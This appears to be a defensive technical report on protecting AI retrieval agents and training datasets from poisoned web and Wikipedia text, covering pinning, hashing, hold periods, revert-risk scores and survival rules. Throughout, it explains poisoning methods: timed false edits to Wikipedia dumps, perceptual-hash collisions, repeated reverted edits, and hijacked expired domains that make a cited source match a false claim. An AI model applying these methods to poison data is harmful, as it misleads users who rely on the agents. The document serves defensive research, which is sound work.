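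The more pages a developer pins, the more likely it is that some of them contain false text. Suppose a developer pins 1,000 Wikipedia articles at once, and each article receives one false edit a month that lasts 2.5 hours. On average, between three and four of the pinned articles will contain false text. About as many of the live articles would be wrong at any moment, but the affected articles would change from hour to hour. The pinned ones stay wrong until somebody replaces them, so a user who keeps asking about one of those subjects gets a wrong answer every time.

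A reviewer who read all 1,000 articles would probably notice if a living executive were falsely reported dead, but would probably miss a plausible false sentence with a footnote. A false biography of John Seigenthaler stayed on Wikipedia for about four months in 2005, so anyone who pinned it during that time would have kept the hoax after Wikipedia removed it.

Pinning therefore works best when the review is good. It protects the reviewer's judgement from later changes, but it can't improve that judgement.

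### The cost of a strict match

Carlini and colleagues measured how many pictures a strict hash check would discard. They had the original CC-3M pictures, downloaded in 2018, and downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, which had changed.

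A strict check would therefore have rejected 62% of the pictures that were still online and left a third of the original dataset. Most of the changes were presumably harmless. Websites may recompress, crop or resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash. When the researchers searched CC-3M for bought domains, they found only a squatter's advertisements. But nobody inspected all 1.8 million pictures, so the share of harmful changes is unknown.

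If the changes came at a steady rate, about 18% of the surviving pictures changed each year. Text pages would probably change more often, because many carry menus, advertisements or the current date. A developer can lose fewer pages by hashing only each page's main text. The hash should cover exactly the text that the model will read, or an attacker could put a false statement in a part of the page that the check ignores.

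Rejecting a page may also hurt an agent more than rejecting a picture hurts a training set. If no other page on the allowlist answers a question, the agent has to leave it unanswered or rely on its training.

### Why looser matching can be fooled

One remedy is to accept pages that nearly match the snapshot. For pictures, programmers use a perceptual hash, which gives similar results for pictures that look alike. A resized photograph would pass, and a picture of something else would usually fail. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes.

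An attacker can exploit the tolerance that lets perceptual hashes accept harmless changes. The algorithm is usually public, so the attacker can run it privately, slightly altering a harmful picture and checking its hash until it is close enough to the one recorded for the original picture. Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. SHA-256 resists this method because even a small alteration changes the hash completely, so repeated attempts get no closer to a match.

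With text, an attacker may not need a sophisticated method, because a check loose enough to accept a new menu on a page would also accept a changed drug dose.

It seems safer to keep the strict check and, when it fails, let the agent continue reading the stored copy while a person reviews the changes. This requires storing the text as well as the hash, and the agent may give outdated answers until the review is done. If a developer has pinned 2,000 pages and their text changes as often as the pictures in CC-3M did, the check would report about 360 changes a year. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 12 hours.

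### How often to refresh a copy

A pinned page goes out of date when the facts change. How often it should be refreshed depends on how quickly that happens. If a change is equally likely to come at any time between two refreshes, the copy is out of date for half an interval on average, which gives:

**share of time out of date ≈ refresh interval / (2 × average time between real changes)**

A pinned snapshot is rarely out of date if it is refreshed much more often than its source changes. For example, if a drug's dosing advice changes about once a year, a copy refreshed every 30 days would be out of date about 4% of the time.

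A live page can be wrong as well. A Wikipedia article with one false edit a month, lasting 2.5 hours, is false about 0.35% of the time. A pinned copy is out of date equally often if the developer allows five hours between refreshes for every month between real changes. With longer intervals, the pinned copy is wrong more often than the live article. The table shows the result for some invented cases, assuming that a person spends 15 minutes reviewing the page at each refresh:

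| Fact | Time between real changes | Refresh interval | Hours of review a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a river | 10 years | 25 days | 4 |
| Name of a chief executive | 5 years | 12.5 days | 7 |
| Dosing advice for a drug | 1 year | 2.5 days | 37 |
| An airline's baggage fees | 3 months | 15 hours | 146 |
| An exchange rate | 1 day | 10 minutes | 13,140 |

These hours are for a single page. Pinning takes little work for the river page but makes no sense for the exchange rate, which an agent should read live. A program can reduce the work by comparing hashes at each refresh, so a person reads only the pages that have changed.

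The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every false edit, which favours pinning, and that editors update the live article as soon as the facts change, which favours the live article. It also counts all errors equally, although an outdated fact was once true, while an attacker can choose a false one to do as much harm as possible. A developer who worries mainly about attacks might therefore accept a longer interval.

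The choice also depends on the site. A drug regulator's domain is unlikely to lapse and the public can't edit its pages, so reading the live page makes sense. The main risk for a small society's website is losing its domain. If 1% of such domains change hands each year and nobody notices for six months, a stranger controls the average site 0.5% of the time. That is similar to the figure for Wikipedia, but the false text could stay up for months instead of hours.

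### Copying in a random order

A pinned snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied, so the moment of copying matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to make copying safer for Wikipedia's dumps.

Their attack relied on Wikimedia copying articles in a predictable order. If the software copied them in a random order over 24 hours, an attacker wouldn't know when it would reach a particular article. A false edit that lasts 2.5 hours, the researchers' average, would be in place for only about a tenth of that time:

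**protected share = 1 − average survival time / copying time = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%**

The remaining 10% isn't comparable to the 6.5% that the same researchers estimated for timed edits under the old system, because the 6.5% is a lower bound. A fairer comparison is with the roughly 32% of reverted false edits that had lasted an hour, since the researchers found that an attacker could predict the copying time to within an hour. By that measure, a random order might reduce the attacker's chance from roughly 32% to 10%.

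Most of the remaining 10% comes from false edits that last more than a day. Copying in a random order doesn't stop these, because such an edit made just before the copying starts gets into the dump whatever the order.

The researchers also assume that nobody puts the false text back after a reversion. If an attacker used other accounts to restore it four times, and each of the five edits lasted 2.5 hours, the false text would be in place for 12.5 of the 24 hours and the protection would fall to about 48%. Editors would probably revert the later attempts faster or restrict who can edit the page.

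Changing the order in which articles are copied would help small Wikipedias least. If copying one takes only an hour, a false edit that lasts 2.5 hours can stay up for the whole run, whatever the order. To protect these wikis, Wikimedia would have to spread the copying over a day or more, although it could finish much sooner.

### Holding a copy before release

The other proposal is a hold period. Wikimedia would copy an article, wait, and apply any reversions that trusted editors made in the meantime before publishing the copy. An attacker could still get a false sentence into the first copy, but it would be published only if no trusted editor reverted it during the hold.

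According to the researchers' survival data, lengthening the hold from five minutes to one day would reduce the share of false edits left in the copy from about 50% to 10%. A one-hour hold would leave about 32%. The one-day hold would delay the dump by a day, which matters little for a file that appeared only twice a month in 2022 and is now monthly.

The estimate assumes that editors keep checking the live article during the hold as they did in 2021 and 2022. It also leaves out false edits that nobody ever reverted, so the actual share caught would be lower. Carlini and colleagues specify trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the hold to remove true statements from the copy. They also warn that attackers could choose articles or languages with few active editors, where a day may not be enough, or make changes too subtle for a human reviewer to notice.

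Adding a random order to a one-day hold would help little, because the false edits that get past the hold last more than a day, and a random order can't stop most of those either.

A hold could also help a search service. If Google had waited an hour before copying changes from Wikipedia into its panels, the first false report of Altman's death would not have appeared there, because volunteers removed it from Wikipedia after 42 minutes. But Google would also have reported real deaths an hour late.

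Neither method seems to be in use. Carlini and colleagues report no change at Wikimedia after they notified it, and neither method appears in the engineers' later plan for new exports.

A hold also works only if someone corrects the page while the copy waits. Wikipedia has volunteers who do this, but most websites don't. If a stranger has re-registered a site's expired domain, the false text will still be there after a month.

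## Can the edit history show that a page is unsafe to use?

Developers can delay their agents' use of new Wikipedia edits without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce a hold period. Wikipedia publishes the edit history of every article, so a program that fetches articles for an agent can check how old the current text is, who wrote it and whether anybody has undone it.

### What a program can read

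Programs can download the list of an article's revisions free of charge, and Wikimedia's commercial feed adds more information. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* describes these signals, among others:

| Signal | What the program receives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | A number that rises with every edit, and the time of the change | A recent edit may be a correction |
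| Editor | Name, number of edits, age of the account, special rights, and whether it is a bot | An experienced editor can be wrong or dishonest |
| Size | The article's length now and before the edit | Changing a digit in a drug dose doesn't change the length |
| Comment and tags | The editor's explanation and any labels on the edit | The editor can write anything in the comment |
| Protection | Any limits on who may edit the page | Administrators often add them only after trouble starts |
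| Watchers | How many accounts follow the page | Some of those people may no longer visit |

The feed describes only the latest revision in full, and gives just the number and length of the one before it. A program that needs to know about earlier reversions must request the list of revisions separately or save each revision as it arrives. Wikimedia also offers a version that divides articles into sections and tables, which is easier for AI systems to use, but developers who choose it must request the protection status, number of watchers and previous revision separately.

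Signals can also contradict each other. In the example in Wikimedia's documentation, the edit summary is for reformatting one link, by a bot with more than 3.6 million edits, but the article is about 65,000 characters shorter than before. Wikimedia may have combined two records to make the example. In real data, a program should respond to such a mismatch by keeping the older text until someone has reviewed the edit.

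For new articles, the feed also shows whether Wikipedia is asking search engines not to list the page. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that this request lasts until a volunteer reviews the article or it turns 90 days old. The false biography of John Seigenthaler lasted about four months, so under this rule search engines could have listed it for the last month even if nobody had reviewed it.

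Wikimedia calls these fields credibility signals. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals*, they are not judgements about whether an edit is good or bad, and no AI decides whether the content is accurate. Customers have to choose their own rules.

### How accurate is the revert-risk score?

One signal is the revert-risk score, from 0 to 1, which a machine-learning model uses to estimate how likely editors are to revert a revision. Wikimedia suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to accept an edit or wait for the next one.

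*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes a model of this kind built with data from 47 languages. Given one edit that editors reverted and one that they kept, both chosen at random, the model gives the reverted edit the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES, the system Wikipedia was then using. When the new model was set to catch three-quarters of the reverted edits, only 28% of the edits it flagged had been reverted. The figure for ORES was 22%.

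More recent results come from Wikimedia's engineers, who needed a threshold for each language so that a dashboard could show volunteers the riskiest edits. They used edits made since August 2024 and chose thresholds at which the model would wrongly flag about 15% of the edits that editors had kept. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* lists the counts, from which these percentages follow:

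| Wikipedia | Threshold | Reverted edits that the model flagged | Flagged edits that editors had reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 97% | 23% |
| German | 0.56 | 80% | 18% |
| Urdu | 0.26 | 80% | 1% |
| Hindi | 0.88 | 57% | 36% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 56% | 9% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% | 14% |

The thresholds show that the same score means different things in different languages. On the Malay Wikipedia, 15% of the edits that editors kept scored above 0.94, so the score isn't the probability that an edit is bad. Using one threshold for every language would reject many good edits in Malay or miss many bad ones in Lithuanian.

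False alarms are less of a problem for a retrieval agent than for a volunteer, who has to read each flagged edit. The agent can keep using the previous revision for longer. Flagging 15% of good edits may therefore be acceptable if the agent waits longer before using them instead of rejecting them permanently. Permanent rejection would be worse on a rarely edited page, because the agent may be left with the old revision for months until the next edit.

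A deeper limitation of the score is that the model learns to predict which edits will be reverted, not which are false. Editors reverted about 1 in 25 of the German edits but only about 1 in 530 of the Urdu ones. Urdu editors may make fewer bad edits, or fewer people may be checking them. A false sentence that nobody notices is labeled a good edit, both in the training data and in the data used to measure the model's accuracy. None of these figures measure how well the model detects a neutrally worded false sentence with a footnote.

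### Pages where edits wait for review

Administrators put some Wikipedia articles under pending changes, which hides edits by new or unregistered users from ordinary readers until someone with reviewing rights approves them. The German Wikipedia uses a similar system for nearly all its articles.

This helps an agent only if it reads the approved version. Wikimedia's live feed sends the latest revision after every edit, so an agent using it might receive text that readers of the German site haven't seen yet. A field in the feed marks whether a revision is "flagged stable", which should let a program wait for the approved one.

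Reviewers on German Wikipedia look for obvious vandalism but don't confirm every fact. An approved page is therefore unlikely to contain a false claim that a living executive was assassinated, but it could still have a wrong date with a convincing footnote.

### A survival rule

A program can do something similar for any Wikipedia article by using the newest revision that has stood for at least time T. The exact definition of "stood" matters a lot.

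If the rule requires only that a revision be at least T old, it delays false text but doesn't block it. With T set to one hour, an agent that opened Sam Altman's biography at 11:00 UTC on 12 August 2026 would have read the article as it stood at 10:00, which falsely said that he was dead, even though a volunteer had corrected it at 10:29.

If a page counts as safe only after nobody has edited it for a time T, even a corrected comma restarts the wait. Altman's biography received 22 edits on 12 August, or about one every 65 minutes. With T set to a day, the agent would have had to use text from before 12 August until the page had gone a day without edits, even if some of the new edits were true and important.

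A better version of the rule is:

**use the newest revision that is at least T old and that nobody has since undone**

A program can find undone edits by comparing the content hashes of revisions. If a revision has the same hash as an earlier one, somebody has restored the old text, and the program can discard every revision between the two.

Sometimes a volunteer corrects a false sentence by rewriting it, so the new revision's hash matches no earlier one. The false revision then appears not to have been undone, and the rule would select it once it was T old, even if the live article had already been corrected. The program can prevent this by checking that each sentence it uses is still in the live article. But then a vandal who deleted a true warning from the article would also remove it from the agent's answers. When a sentence has disappeared, it may be safest to show the agent both versions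 and note that editors may disagree about it.

T must also be longer than any delay in the feed. In the documentation's example, Wikimedia's feed published an event 26 minutes after recording it. With a delay that long and T set to ten minutes, the program would accept false edits before the feed showed that volunteers had already reverted them.

### The Altman edit with three values of T

The table applies the rule to the first false edit, which an editor made at 09:47 and a volunteer reverted at 10:29. For comparison, it includes a hypothetical true edit saved at 09:47 on the same page. The second column uses survival data from Carlini and colleagues. The ten-minute share is a range because the published figures are for five minutes (about half) and 30 minutes (about 35%).

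| T | Share of reverted edits that last longer than T | When the agent repeats the false edit | When the agent can use the true edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 35% to 50% | 09:57 to 10:29 | From 09:57 |
| 1 hour | About 32% | Never | From 10:47 |
| 1 day | About 10% | Never | From 09:47 on 13 August |

A ten-minute wait would have cut the agent's exposure only from 42 minutes to 32. A one-hour wait would have blocked the edit completely, along with the later false edits that day, since the Wikimedia Foundation said volunteers reverted them all within 43 minutes.

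The one-day wait adds no protection in this case and delays every true edit by a day. IT之家's *维基百科信息遭恶意篡改，谷歌搜索误显示OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼死讯* (2026) reports that the page had five updates earlier in August, each on a different day. An agent with a one-day wait could have been a version behind on up to five of the month's first eleven days. Most of those edits probably made little difference to any answer, but if Altman had really died, the agent would have described him as alive for another day.

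Removing false text can also remove true edits. Suppose somebody had added a correct fact to Altman's biography at 10:10, while the false text was still there. A volunteer who restored the version from before 09:47 would have removed the correct fact too. The program would then discard it as an undone edit until somebody added it again.

Wikipedia's software had flagged the first false edit as possibly unsourced. A program that waited longer on edits with this flag could have blocked this one while keeping T short for other edits. It would also delay some true additions by people who forgot the footnote, but that seems reasonable for biographies of living people.

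### How much false text does waiting remove?

A one-hour wait blocks about two-thirds of the edits that editors later revert. These are the short-lived edits, which an agent is least likely to read anyway, so the wait reduces the agent's exposure to false edits by less than two-thirds.

The survival data puts a limit on the time saved by a one-hour wait. During the first five minutes, at most 100% of the false edits are still there. From then until the half-hour mark at most 50% remain, and in the second half-hour at most 35%:

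**time saved per false edit ≤ (5 × 100%) + (25 × 50%) + (30 × 35%) = 28 minutes**

The average false edit lasts at least 2.5 hours, so a one-hour wait removes less than a fifth of an agent's exposure to it. If an article receives one false edit a month, the wait prevents at most 5.6 hours of exposure a year. The agent also sees every real change an hour late. The wait is worthwhile for a fact that changes once a year, but not for a page where important facts change every day, since the agent would be out of date for 365 hours a year.

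By the same method, a one-day wait prevents at least 2.6 hours of exposure per false edit, or more than 31 hours a year at one false edit a month. It also leaves the text outdated for 24 hours after each real change. The share of exposure that remains depends on how long the longest-lasting tenth of false edits stay up, which the published figures don't include.

The best value of T therefore depends on the question. An agent could use a short T for sports results and a T of a day or more for drug doses. Wikimedia's feed also marks articles about major breaking news. For those, neither waiting nor trusting the newest text works well, so the agent would do better to look for a second source and tell the user that the article is still changing.

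### When survival proves little

A sentence that has lasted for a day is more believable only if somebody would probably have removed it if it were false. This can be written as a formula, where f is the share of new edits that are false and s is the share of false edits that are still there after T. Assuming that editors leave all true edits alone:

**chance that a surviving edit is false = (f × s) / (f × s + 1 − f)**

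Suppose that 2% of new edits are false. On a busy page where editors remove 90% of false edits within a day, an edit that has lasted a day has about a 0.2% chance of being false. On a page that hardly anybody checks, editors might remove only 10% in that time, which leaves the chance at about 1.8%, close to the original 2%.

The number of watchers might help a program tell these pages apart. The program could require a longer wait or a second source for pages with few watchers. Wikimedia's feed omits empty fields, so the program should treat a missing count as unknown, not as a sign that the page is safe.

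How strongly the number of watchers or readers affects detection is less clear. Carlini and colleagues expected slower review on quiet pages but did not measure it. The closest measurement comes from Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone can edit and that Wikipedia and many other services use. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) found that vandalism of text there lasted more than twice as long in other languages as in English. Editors also reverted more than twice as large a share of the non-English edits, so the longer survival means they were slower or had more to revert, not that they ignored this content.

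If the same ratio held on Wikipedia, a developer would need to at least double T for the other languages to get similar protection. Wikidata has short labels and descriptions instead of articles, though, so Wikipedia's ratio may be different.

Attention can also bring vandals, as it did on Altman's page. In *Editorial governance under pressure* (2026), Formisano, Hine and colleagues studied this kind of pressure on American politicians' pages around the 2024 presidential election. They combined revert-risk predictions with more than 1,700 hand-labelled edits. They note that few studies have looked at how Wikipedia's volunteers cope during politically sensitive periods.

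Three kinds of editor can defeat the rule even on a watched page. One is the patient editor. A false sentence that looks ordinary can outlast any T a developer would choose, and a firm paid to rewrite an article can defend its wording for months.

Another attacker may keep trying. If each attempt has a 50% chance of lasting five minutes, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 88% of the time. If the text must last a day and each attempt has a 10% chance of doing so, the figure is 27%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which overstates the danger because repetition alerts editors. A program can also easily recognise repetition in the edit history. If editors have already removed a sentence once, the program can refuse to use it again until much more time has passed.

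The third has an established account. In the tests of the multilingual model, whether the editor was anonymous influenced the score more than any other feature. Wikimedia Enterprise (2023) tells customers that advanced editing rights are typically a sign of trust. This is sensible on average, because most vandals don't spend years earning a reputation. But an account can be stolen, and an experienced editor may take money from a client. A long record should therefore shorten the wait only slightly, if at all.

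### Following the footnote

An agent can open the source cited for a Wikipedia sentence and check that it supports the sentence. Unlike waiting, this might show whether the sentence is true. It should catch long-lived errors, such as the paragraphs in translated articles that cited unrelated material. The check fails when the source is a newspaper article that copied the claim from Wikipedia, and the agent often can't open a source that is a book.

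An allowlist can interfere with this check because footnotes lead to thousands of sites, and a strict filter blocks those that aren't on the list. The developer can let the agent open any site that an allowlisted page cites, but then anyone who can add a footnote to Wikipedia can also give the agent access to another site.

Checking a sentence against its cited source fails completely when somebody has taken over the source's domain. For example, a Wikipedia article on a drug might cite a medical society for the maximum dose. If the society's domain lapses, a stranger can register it and publish a different dose at the same address. If anyone then changes the article to match, the agent finds that the sentence agrees with its source. A volunteer who opens the footnote finds the same thing, so the false sentence may also last longer.

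Source ratings alone don't solve this. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that rates the reliability of the web domains that articles cite. Wikimedia Enterprise supplies one score that estimates how much an article needs more citations and another, called Reference Risk, that concerns the quality of its existing references. A rating attached to a domain name has the same weakness as an allowlist entry, because a new owner of the domain inherits the rating until somebody updates it.

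The date the current registration began is more useful here. Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org* describes a website that volunteers are building to help editors judge sources. The site gives registration dates and reliability assessments for more than 70,000 websites. The English Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources covers only a few hundred and isn't designed for programs to read.

A program could compare that date with the date of the footnote, which it can find in the article's history:

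| Footnote added | Current registration began | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1998 | Check the page as usual |
| 2015 | March 2026 | Read an archived copy from about 2015 |
| June 2026 | March 2026 | Treat the source as a new site, whatever its old reputation |

In the middle row, the society probably still owned the domain when the editor cited it, so an archived copy should show what the editor read. In the last row, the footnote was added after the domain was registered, so a program that only looked for registrations later than the footnote would miss the problem. The program also has to check whether the domain was newly registered when an editor cited it. Neither check would detect private sales or hacked servers.

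### Agents that receive the history

Two works from 2026 come close to testing whether language models can use this kind of information, but each does something different.

*Positions Are Not Facts* tested how much earlier text a model needs to keep to answer questions about past versions of Wikipedia articles and what had changed. It gave models the articles' revision histories without information about the editors, so a model could not have distrusted an edit because a new account had made it. The questions were about what a past version said, not which version an agent should believe. The study does point out that text from an older revision may still be correct, which matters for a survival rule.

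*LMLineage* (2026) describes a system that labels each sentence in an agent's output with the type of source it came from (such as a web page, a tool or the user), the particular source (such as a web address or file name), and a number for how strongly that source contributed. The labels stay with the text in later steps, so if an agent reuses a claim ten steps after reading it, a person can still trace it to the page.

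Such a record would help a developer clean up after a bad edit by identifying every answer that used the affected page. But the usual address of a Wikipedia article leads to its newest version, so the developer would also have to store the revision number. Otherwise, the record would lead to the corrected article, and the false answer would appear to have no cause.

The model may also not need the edit history. A program can apply the survival rule before the model reads anything, so the model can't ignore the warning. The model's judgement would be more useful where a fixed rule works badly, such as with a 20-minute-old report of a death. The model could then search for a second report, or tell the user that the claim is new and unconfirmed.

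### Sites that publish no history

Most sites on a typical allowlist don't publish old versions of their pages. A hospital or medical society can change a page without leaving any public record of the old text, when it changed or who changed it. Some pages show the date of their last update, but the site's owner sets that date, and a new owner can set it to anything.

A developer could save copies of these pages and measure how long each sentence has lasted. This would show when the text changed, but a sentence's age would be almost no evidence of whether it was true. Only the site's owner can remove a false sentence, and after a takeover the owner is the person who published it.

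Carlini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Common Crawl. It has no trusted curator who could detect malicious changes, and honest versions of a page can differ by any amount, so a program can't use the size of a change to spot a suspicious version. They suggested accepting a claim only when many different sites agree on it. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but copied articles could still be mistaken for independent agreement.

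Search services remove the edit history even when the site has one. An agent that reads a Wikipedia article through a search company's cache may receive the text without a revision number, so it can't look up how old that version was or whether a volunteer has reverted it. onyxdigital proposes that companies that copy from sources like Wikipedia publish how long they take to pick up corrections. Until they do, a developer using a survival rule has to fetch the articles directly from Wikimedia.
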